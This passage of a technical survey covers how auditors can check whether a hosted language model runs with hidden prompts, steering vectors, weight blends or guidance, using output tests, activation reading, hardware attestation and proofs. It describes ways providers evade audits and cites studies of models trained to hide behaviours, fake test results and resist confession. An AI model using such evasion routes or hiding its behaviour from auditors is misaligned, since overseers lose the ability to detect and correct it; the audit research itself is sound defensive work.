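Wang and colleagues scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter this way, and 44% departed from the official template. Only nine endpoints reported a constant surplus of tokens, which could indicate a hidden prompt. The surplus was one token for five of them and 25 at most. Other endpoints used a shorter template than the official one, or gave counts that varied from call to call.

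If the hospital's declared policy is 200 tokens long, a surplus of 200 tokens in the reported count would be consistent with it. The count shows only the length of the added text, so a reckless policy of the same length would produce the same count. This check also depends on the service reporting the count honestly, and a patient's chat window normally doesn't show it.

### Services that recognise the audit

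A company that expects an audit may try to disguise a cheaper model as the genuine one. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. Instructing the cheaper model to imitate the genuine one never worked. Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's tool choices evaded detection by AgentProv in the situations used in training, but not in new ones. Mixing in answers from the genuine model worked only when that model handled at least 40% to 50% of requests, which gives up much of the saving.

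They concede that they can't detect a service that recognises the test questions and answers them exactly as the genuine model would, if they rely on those questions alone. They suggest keeping some questions private and replacing them often. This should also help the hospital's auditor, since a server could apply the declared caution only to questions that look like a test. Questions copied from real patients would be the hardest to recognise as tests.

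### Marking the reasoning summary

Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a hidden mark in that summary. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor chooses a secret list of tokens for each model and trains a small adapter that makes the model's summaries use those tokens more often. To check the model later, the auditor needs only a summary and the list. If the summary contains too few of the listed tokens, it probably came from another model.

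With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject. The four models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection on maths problems to 79% on average, and to 57% for the hardest pair of models. In the worst case, 63% of forged summaries passed.

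The method suits a provider that wants to be audited, because the provider has to cooperate at the start. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a genuine summary doesn't prove where the answer came from if one system writes the summary and another writes the answer. The hospital has a further problem because the mark identifies a model, not its settings. An auditor might be able to train a separate mark for each level of caution, but an administrator could then keep the high-caution mark while turning down the caution.

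### Why answers seldom identify the mechanism

The rank test treats compressed weights, fine-tuning, an added prompt and a different model as the same kind of change, and any of them can produce the same positive result. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that a test of answers alone can't determine which change caused a difference.

One study tested four current models by asking each to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five questions. Each audit costs less than five cents. The study kept each model the same and tried up to 26 changes to its configuration, such as a neutral system prompt or a lower temperature. For GPT-6 Sol, every change in the most severe group set off the alarm in all 100 audits, so an alarm is poor evidence that the model itself has changed. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the minor changes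 went unnoticed in at least 69% of audits and at least one severe change went unnoticed in all of them, so the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the settings are unchanged.

Miao and colleagues can identify a substituted model if they have already recorded how each candidate model answers. In simulations with 16 models, ten answers to each question were enough to identify the right one 99.9% of the time. An auditor could try the same method on settings by recording how the model answers under the declared policy, without it, and at several strengths of a steering vector. But the true setting has to be among the candidates, and there are too many possible prompts and vectors to record them all.

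The hardest changes to detect are storing a steering vector as a bias and merging an adapter into the model's weights. Both conversions leave every token's probability the same apart from rounding, so an outsider couldn't detect them even from a million answers.

If a service reveals token probabilities, they help an outsider a little. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) starts from the fact that a model computes its logits by multiplying a few thousand final activations by a fixed matrix of weights, which limits the possible combinations of logits. In a toy model with one final activation $h$ and three tokens, for example, the matrix might give logits of $(h, 2h, 3h)$, which are always evenly spaced.

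A new prompt, a conditioning token or a steering vector changes $h$ and leaves the spacing even. Guidance from a table of words that adds 1 to the second logit breaks the pattern, and so does fine-tuning that alters the matrix. The method can't detect a blend that doesn't change the matrix, or guidance that compares two prompts on the same model, because both keep the spacing even. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost between about $400 and $2,700 if the service returns token probabilities, and about $16,000 if it doesn't. Either way, the service has to let callers adjust chosen logits.

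### What answers can reveal about each mechanism

System prompts leave the most evidence. An auditor can test for a known prompt, estimate a hidden prompt's length from the token count, and sometimes get the model to output the hidden prompt, though the output may be inaccurate.

A conditioning token is harder to identify. Swapping one caution marker for another should change the answers, but the token count stays the same if each marker is a single token. The test by Richter and colleagues would probably miss undeclared markers, since they say it is not designed to catch isolated behaviour such as a backdoor.

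Steering vectors add no tokens, and nobody seems to have tried these tests on a steered model. A strong vector might be detectable from repetition or bad arithmetic, but compressed weights or a high temperature could cause similar faults. The auditor could conclude that something was wrong with the assistant without learning the cause.

For weight interpolation, there is better evidence that an outsider could detect a change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples, and their test could detect the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. To estimate λ, an auditor would need both original models to build blends at several values and see which blend's answers match best. The estimate would be imprecise wherever behaviour barely changes with λ, as with visible reasoning in the Qwen3-4B blend when λ is above 0.7.

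Guidance during decoding would probably be detectable if it were strong. Gao and colleagues' test detected a watermark that added 2.5 to the logits of certain tokens. But if the guidance favoured cautious words, a prompt asking for careful language could have the same effect. These two-sample tests also compare sets of answers, so a patient who complains about one reply can't use them to learn which setting produced it. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks that use the random seed behind a particular answer, but those checks need the server's cooperation.

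## What can an auditor find by examining a model's weights and activations?

A steering vector is hard to identify from a model's answers alone, but it has to change the activations, so an auditor who can examine those can look for it more directly.

### Detecting a steering vector

Activations vary from one text to the next even when nobody is steering, so the auditor has to separate the vector's push from ordinary variation. Fonseca Rivera and Africa measure how clearly the push stands out with a signal-to-noise ratio:

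$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

Here $v$ is the vector, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together. If the activations vary independently, each entry of $v$ is squared and divided by the variance of its activation, and the part under the root is the sum of the results.

For the caution vector from earlier, (2, −1), if the first activation has a standard deviation of 4 and the second has one of 0.5, the sum is 4/16 + 1/0.25 = 4.25. The vector changes the second activation less, but that activation contributes almost all of the sum because it normally hardly varies. The ratio is then about 2.06α. If the auditor accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, the best possible test detects the vector 27% of the time at α = 0.5, 66% at α = 1 and 99% at α = 2. These rates assume that the variation follows a bell curve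 and that the auditor knows which vector to look for.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their adapters for reporting steering vectors on seven open models, using 500 concepts such as London. They added a concept's vector in some examples and a random vector or nothing in others. The table shows the results for 121 new concepts.

| Model | Reported a vector before training | Reported a vector after training | Named the right concept after training |
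|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported a vector when there wasn't one. Detection rose sharply with the vector's strength, as the formula predicts. Gemma detected none of the vectors at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

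Detection depended as much on a vector's direction as on its strength. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors by other methods, Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors (cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more), but at most 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. If a hospital administrator used a vector that pointed in a direction unlike those of the training vectors, it would probably go undetected.

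Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. On factual questions, steering towards a wrong answer worked more often on all five trained models than on their untrained versions. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B also complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1% before training. The hospital shouldn't give patients an assistant with this training, especially as the training also makes models worse at maths. The auditor doesn't need the patients' assistant to have it, because the test behind the formula is only a weighted sum of activations, which separate software could compute from a recording.

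The auditor doesn't need statistics if they have a clean copy of the model and a recording of the live server's input and activations. The same model computes the same activations from the same input, apart from rounding, so the auditor can run the recorded input through the copy and subtract the copy's activations from the server's. If the copy's activations at some layer are (1, 3) and the server's were (2, 2.5), the difference is (1, −0.5), which is the caution vector at a strength of 0.5. This works for a vector in any direction, including one the auditor has never seen.

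### Asking the assistant whether someone is steering it

An auditor without a recording could ask the assistant whether its activations had been altered, but its answer would be much weaker evidence. In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers told Claude models that someone might inject a thought into their activations, then added a concept's vector in some runs. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing and correctly naming the concept about 20% of the time, given a suitable layer and strength. The company's production models raised no false alarms in 100 runs without a vector. If such a model reported an injected thought, the report would be worth following up, but a denial would be very weak evidence that nothing had been injected.

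A model that correctly answers "yes" may still give a wrong explanation. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could notice something unusual but couldn't reliably identify it. They tended to make up a common, concrete concept instead. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would have to test the hospital's model before relying on its answers.

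### Translating activations into words

Other tools try to read what the activations contain. One approach, LatentQA, trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models, which they call activation oracles, on about a million varied examples. In some examples, the oracle had to answer questions about the system prompt in a conversation. It often received activations only from later messages, so it had to learn what traces a prompt leaves there.

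To use an oracle, the auditor records the assistant's activations and asks a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Software adds each recorded list $v_i$ to the oracle's own activations $h_i$ at a placeholder token, after scaling it to the same size:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This is the same operation as steering, except that the oracle has learned to describe the vector it receives.

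Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models with known secrets, which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). Some of these models follow an encoded instruction in their input but refuse to reveal it, much like an assistant with a confidential prompt. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool that used activations. Other models hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle found that word 21% of the time, compared with 4%.

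In a test closer to the hospital's situation, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, mixed with ordinary chat. They gave the oracle the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations, and an AI agent used its answers to work out what had changed. The agent's average score was 2 out of 5, meaning it identified the subject of the fine-tuning but not that anything was wrong with it. Most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible. Still, the hospital's auditor might learn from such a tool that someone had trained the assistant on medical advice, but not whether the advice was cautious or reckless.

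Oracles also give made-up answers, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that improved versions still do this frequently, though less when they receive more activations. An auditor can partly gauge how far to trust an answer by asking the same question several times. Asking the oracle how confident it is seems to work less well, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that steered oracles' stated confidence did not reflect uncertainty present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which fine-tuned oracles fail to mention a concept even when the activations contain it. An auditor should therefore be wary of an oracle supplied by the company under audit.

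### Checking a description by reversing it

Anthropic's newer method, the natural language autoencoder, has a built-in check. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model turns a list of activations $h$ into a written description $z$, and a second model, $AR$, tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

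$$\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2$$

so a description earns a good score if it contains enough information to recover the original numbers. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

A description can score well and still contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check a claim about what a model believes that way.

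Experiments with steering vectors gave indirect support for such claims. Steering Claude Opus 4.6 towards the idea that it was being tested made descriptions of its activations mention testing more often, and steering it the other way made them mention testing less often. This happened even on evaluations where the model never mentioned testing in its answers. An auditor might therefore be able to identify the subject of a hidden steering vector from the activations, although a prompt about the same subject could produce a similar description.

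The method has also helped an AI auditor find a model's hidden motive, though the auditor still failed in most attempts. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the scoring models used in training, which made it do odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor without the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it.

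It is also unclear how much of a description comes from the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the describing model starts as a copy of the model under study, so it may add things it already knows to the description. In the search for the hidden motive, the describing model started from the altered Haiku and had the same knowledge in its weights. This matters less when the auditor wants to know what is in the weights. But when the auditor wants to know which vector or prompt affected a particular answer, the description could confuse its effect with what the model learned in training.

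### Does inside access beat plain questioning?

Tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs have often done better than tools that read its activations. Cywiński and colleagues gave an AI auditor evidence from several methods and measured how often it guessed each model's secret. When the model was made to continue a text instead of answering a question, the auditor identified the encoded instruction or the model's secret knowledge of a user's gender more than 90% of the time. Tools that read activations also improved on plain questioning in those tests, but by less. Almost no method revealed the secret word. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may be missing from its activations too.

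In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. For each behaviour, they trained one version on example conversations and another on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using a mild method and, separately, a stricter one that also penalised confessions, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time.

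The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. The five tools that used activations helped on only some models, as the table shows.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Chat alone | Average with an activation tool |
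|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Mild | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Conversations | Mild | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Documents | Strict | – | 3.5 points lower than chat alone |
| Conversations | Strict | – | 3.8 points lower than chat alone |

Access to a model's internals was very useful in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. But the best question-and-answer tools succeeded in 15 of 16. None of the activation tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else.

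Part of the problem was that the investigator used its evidence poorly. For example, when a tool pointed to programming tests, the investigator might ask general programming questions and miss that the model was faking its test results. Steering the suspect towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often reported faults they didn't have. These results don't show that activations lack the needed information, because a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same tools.

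An auditor with a copy of the model can also use it to train another that confesses to hidden behaviour more often. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained ordinary Llama models to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday questions. Under the most direct questioning, the originals confessed 22% of the time on average and the imitators 65%, measured at the point in the imitators' training when they confessed most. The imitators had apparently learned the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it. The gains were much smaller when the imitator came from a different base model or the original had received the stricter training against confession.

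### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Test models can make tools that examine activations look better than they are. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned their secret-word models without mixing unrelated conversations into the training data, and the tools appeared unrealistically good at finding the word.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, explain why. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

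$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of texts. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the difference revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the difference translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments". When a strong version of the difference was added back to the model as a steering vector, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about high-growth stocks.

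Minder and colleagues gave this evidence to an AI agent and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Comparing activations could complement calculating λ from the weights, since the difference might show what else the cautious version had learned, such as a preference for one company's painkiller. The trace would probably weaken as λ falls, and none of the 33 models was a blend. The auditor would need the original model for both methods.

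Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. They suspect that the trace appears because all the training examples share a subject. Developers often mix their training data for ordinary reasons and could remove the trace by accident, so its absence doesn't show that a model has had no extra training.

### What a copy of the model leaves out

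An auditor who examines a copy of the hospital's model won't find any prompt, vector or decoding rule that only the live server adds. The auditor can learn more from activations recorded on the server if they also have a clean copy of the model and the complete input.

| Setting | Copy of the weights | Activations recorded on the server |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No sign of it | Its effects, and perhaps its general content |
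| Conditioning token | Whether the model responds to the markers tried | The effects of the marker in use |
| Steering vector added by the server | No sign of it | The vector, by subtraction |
| Weight interpolation | λ, if the original models are available | A difference from the original model |
| Decoding-time guidance | No sign of it | No direct sign, because it acts after the last layer |

The recording also has to cover the right layers. If software records only layer 20 and an administrator adds a vector at layer 26, the recorded activations will match those of the clean copy. Recording the last layer as well would reveal that something had changed. To recover the vector, the auditor would need the activations from the layer where the difference first appears.

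## Can hardware or cryptography prove which setting produced an answer?

An auditor who finds a steering vector by subtracting activations relies on a recording made by the hospital's server. An administrator who added the vector could supply a recording from a run without it. To tie an answer to its setting more firmly, the auditor can regenerate the answer and compare the two versions token by token, check a statement signed by the server's hardware, or check a mathematical proof of the computation. These methods usually need help from the hospital or the developer, unlike the statistical tests an outsider can run on answers alone.

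### Re-running an answer with the same random numbers

*DiFR* makes use of how servers choose tokens at random. Most serving software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the random number. Software generates all the random numbers from a single starting number, the seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce them.

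Suppose the unguided logits for "Yes", "Perhaps" and "No" are (2, 1, 0), and the seed gives the random numbers (0.3, 0.9, −0.2). At a temperature of 1, adding the two sets gives totals of (2.3, 1.9, −0.2), so the reply has to begin with "Yes", which has the highest total. If hidden guidance changes the logits to (1, 2, 0), the totals become (1.3, 2.9, −0.2) and the reply begins with "Perhaps". An auditor who re-runs the question without guidance expects "Yes" and records a gap of 0.4 between the unguided totals for "Yes" (2.3) and "Perhaps" (1.9). Without the seed, "Perhaps" would look unremarkable, because the unguided model picks it 24% of the time.

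Even an honest server's answer may not match a re-run perfectly, because chips and software add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In an experiment that *DiFR* cites, a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs, even though the server always picked the most likely token. But with a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. The auditor therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average for servers known to be honest. This takes less computation than generating the answer again, since the model can process a finished text in one pass.

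The researchers tested the method on three open models with up to 30 billion weights. Within 300 tokens, it detected weights compressed to four bits with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation from honest servers and 0.5 means guessing. Detecting compression of the model's stored results for earlier tokens usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The hardest change to detect was raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. On the largest model, the average gap could not distinguish this change from ordinary differences between types of GPU, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps could.

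### Why the re-run needs the whole setting

The main experiments changed the precision, temperature, seed or sampling code, but none changed the prompt or added a steering vector. Either change would alter the logits, so the method should detect it in principle, though the experiments don't show how many tokens detection would take.

To predict the tokens, the auditor needs everything that affects them: the weights, the complete input, any vector with its layer and strength, any guidance code and the sampling options. If an honest hospital declares its own prompt but doesn't know about the developer's, the re-run won't match the hospital's answers. The auditor would learn that the declaration was wrong or incomplete, but not where.

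The hospital also shouldn't choose the seed, because it could search afterwards for one that made a short, reckless reply appear to come from the declared setting. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, avoids this by computing the seed from a random number that the client supplies, together with the prompt and other public information. The server could still refuse to answer until it received a convenient number, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

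When the weights are closed, only the developer can re-run the computation that produced an answer. Re-running it helps the developer find its own bugs, but the hospital's auditor still has to trust what the developer reports.

A second version of *DiFR* needs no shared seed. The server saves a compressed record of its activations as it generates text, and the auditor compares this record with activations from a trusted copy of the model. This method needed only two tokens to detect that a model had been compressed to four bits. But a matching record shows only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could generate the text another way, then run it through the declared model to create the record. *DiFR* points out that a company using a cheaper model to save money would gain nothing from this, since it would still have to run the expensive one.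 But a hospital hiding a less cautious setting isn't trying to save computation, so the extra run would not deter it.

### A signature from the hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change what runs inside it. It can also produce attestations. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

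1. When a program loads, the hardware computes its hash, $m$. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code.
2. The program receives a question $x$, produces a reply $r$ and computes a second hash, $d = H(x, r)$.
3. The hardware signs $m$ and $d$ with a secret key that the machine's owner cannot reach.
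4. The user checks the signature with the hardware platform's public key. The user then hashes the published program and compares the result with $m$, and hashes the question and reply and compares the result with $d$.

Jin and colleagues used this to prove that a guardrail, a program that screens an AI agent's messages, had run before each reply. In simulated attacks, they altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times. Verification detected every change. Running the guardrail inside the environment increased response times by 34% on average, and checking a signature took about 5 milliseconds.

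To keep the developer's agent private, the system loads it and its system prompt after computing $m$, so the signature covers neither. A hospital could therefore use a prompt that played down a medicine's risks and still prove that a filter had checked every reply for doses. The agent also used GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the model's weights were outside the environment too.

Proof that a guardrail ran also doesn't show that it worked. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails, caught only 54% of unsafe content in the experiments. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail for weaknesses. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

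### Linking an answer to an audit

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the model itself inside the environment. The environment first runs the auditor's tests on the model, then publishes a signed record of the score and the hashes of the model and the tests. When a user later asks a question, an environment checks that its loaded model has the same hash, then signs a record linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. A patient could confirm that the auditor had tested the model that answered, and the developer would not have to show the model's weights to the patient or the auditor.

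The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs, generating 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a similar model on a GPU. Newer hardware solves much of this problem. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) ran AI agents on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, both of which support trusted execution, and producing the attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

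A more serious limitation for the hospital is that standard attestation measures the code and the state in which it starts. If an administrator can lower a steering vector's strength from a control panel an hour later, $m$ stays the same and the signature is still valid. To cover such changes, the measured program would have to add the current setting $s$ to the hash it computes for each reply:

$$d = H(x, r, s)$$

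The auditor also has to trust the hardware's maker, whose keys make the signatures believable. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that users can choose which to trust, though a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks that require physical access to the machine. This is a major gap if the hospital keeps the server on site, because the staff who could reach it are among the people the auditor is checking.

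### Signatures that depend on the company's word

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a simpler kind of attestation for existing online services. A trusted party, such as the model's provider, signs a statement linking the user's request to the answer. If a company along the way rewrites the request, it signs a receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. For the hospital, the software firm and the developer, these receipts could show who changed a patient's message and in what order.

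But the receipts cover only the changes each company declares. Guan states that AEX does not prove that no hidden prompt exists, that the service used particular weights, or that the provider was honest. A developer that secretly added an instruction to recommend one pharmacy could still sign a valid statement linking the patient's question to the answer. Ruling out hidden text would require a trusted environment running a published program whose code shows every input the model can receive.

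### What the hash has to cover

To prove which setting produced an answer, the signed record would need hashes of the weights, the serving code, the sampling options, the question and the answer. Each way of adjusting the model's behaviour would add further items.

| Setting | What else the program must hash |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The complete input, with every company's text, any memory of earlier conversations and any documents the assistant looked up |
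| Conditioning token | The complete input as token numbers, and the token list and software that stop patients from producing reserved markers |
| Steering vector | The vector, its layer, strength and token positions, and any rule for when to apply it |
| Weight interpolation | The blended weights in memory, or the adapter and its strength; to prove λ, the original models as well |
| Decoding-time guidance | The second model, scorer or word table, any prompt it uses, its strength and the order of the steps |

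A complete record would also show whether a behaviour had been moved from one mechanism to another. If someone trained the hospital's policy into the weights and deleted the prompt, the hashes of both the weights and the prompt would change.

A hash can prove that the steering vector in use is the file the auditor tested, but not that the file makes the assistant cautious, since a vector that makes it reckless has an equally valid hash. Hashes also don't show how similar two settings are. Raising λ from 0.60 to 0.61 changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model. The auditor therefore has to test a setting first and record its hash with the results. After even a tiny change, someone must either repeat the tests or decide that the old results still apply.

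The signed result is also only as informative as the tests that produced it. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test. A patient could verify that score without learning how the model answers questions about doses.

Hashes are more useful where a description is too vague. For example, they would distinguish the three constitutional adapters that Lowet and Kurzeja trained, which share one description but behave differently.

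An ordinary hash may not keep a simple setting secret. If λ has two decimal places, there are only 101 possible values from 0 to 1, and anyone could hash them all to find the one that matches. Hashing λ together with a secret random number prevents this, and cryptographers call the result a hiding commitment. The hospital can publish the commitment today and reveal λ to an auditor later, and the auditor would notice if the hospital had changed λ in between.

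### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

Cryptographic proofs use commitments to avoid relying on a hardware maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes an approach in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

It may seem odd that anyone could check a computation without repeating it, but random numbers make this possible. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a server claims that

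$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}$$

After the server has committed to this answer, the auditor picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7, and multiplies both sides by them. The right side gives (62, 134). On the left, multiplying the second matrix by the random numbers gives (10, 26), and multiplying the first matrix by that result also gives (62, 134). If the server had claimed 13 instead of 12, the right side would have given (62, 141), which doesn't match the left. With random numbers from a large enough range, a false answer almost never passes. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than the full multiplication.

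Proof systems extend this idea to every step of the model. They derive the random numbers from hashes of the server's messages, so the server can't choose them freely and anyone can check the proof later.

### What a proof costs now

The table compares zkLLM, an earlier system, with Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from November 2026. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the rest come from Solberg, who built Sable.

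| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |

Proving an answer still takes much longer than producing it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. The overhead for Sable is 41 to 50 times, but the two ranges use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient.

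Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. A hospital with 10,000 conversations of that length a day would pay $640 a day and use about 11 GPUs full-time to make the proofs. It could more easily afford to prove a random sample, or only the answers that patients dispute.

A proof may also cover only part of a reply. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional version checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. Sable checks the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stopped.

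Both systems work on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary between machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The hospital would have to run this version for its patients and test its caution again. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and someone could reconstruct them from about 19,000 proofs. That doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but it rules Sable out for a closed one.

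### What a valid proof would rule out

A Sable proof covers the whole computation, from the committed weights and the complete input to the final token. If a hidden steering vector or guidance rule changed the reply, the hospital could not produce a valid proof, because the reply would not match that computation. The auditor would not need to know what kind of hidden setting to look for. Solberg also requires the verifier to have the complete input, including any system prompt, and to reject a proof that depends on hidden text.

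The same strictness would prevent the hospital from using some settings openly. Sable has no step for adding a steering vector or guidance, so someone would have to extend it before the hospital could prove an answer that used either. A blend or merged adapter is easier to accommodate, because the commitment can cover the resulting weights.

A developer that wants to keep its prompt secret needs a different design. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a single commitment to the weights, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. The server runs the model normally, and a separate program later proves a random sample of the steps. An auditor could confirm that the prompt had not changed since the developer committed to it but could not read it, so neither the auditor nor the hospital would know whether the prompt was a good one.

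At the default settings, Song's guarantee also tolerates violations in just under half of the computation or just under half of the generated tokens. Song designed it to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly leaves out small changes to the output. Guidance that altered only the word naming a dose could therefore go undetected, and so could a steering vector at a single layer. The thresholds can be lower, but proofs then take more computation. Even at the default, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

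*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a check that takes much less computation. The server commits to all of its activations in about six milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. A single check leaves most of the computation unexamined, so it is better suited to detecting a substituted model than one altered setting.

### How ready these methods are

Ansari found that 15 of the 20 ways of governing models at runtime already have a commercial base, meaning that a major provider uses the underlying technology in a product. This doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on it. For example, a cloud company may sell trusted execution environments even though no hospital assistant includes its steering vector in the signed record.

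As the earlier comparison of users and deployers showed, none of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Such a deployer might also be able to pressure the hardware's maker. An ordinary hospital is a much weaker opponent, but Ansari concludes that the commercial readiness holds only if the deployer cooperates and users have low or moderate capabilities.

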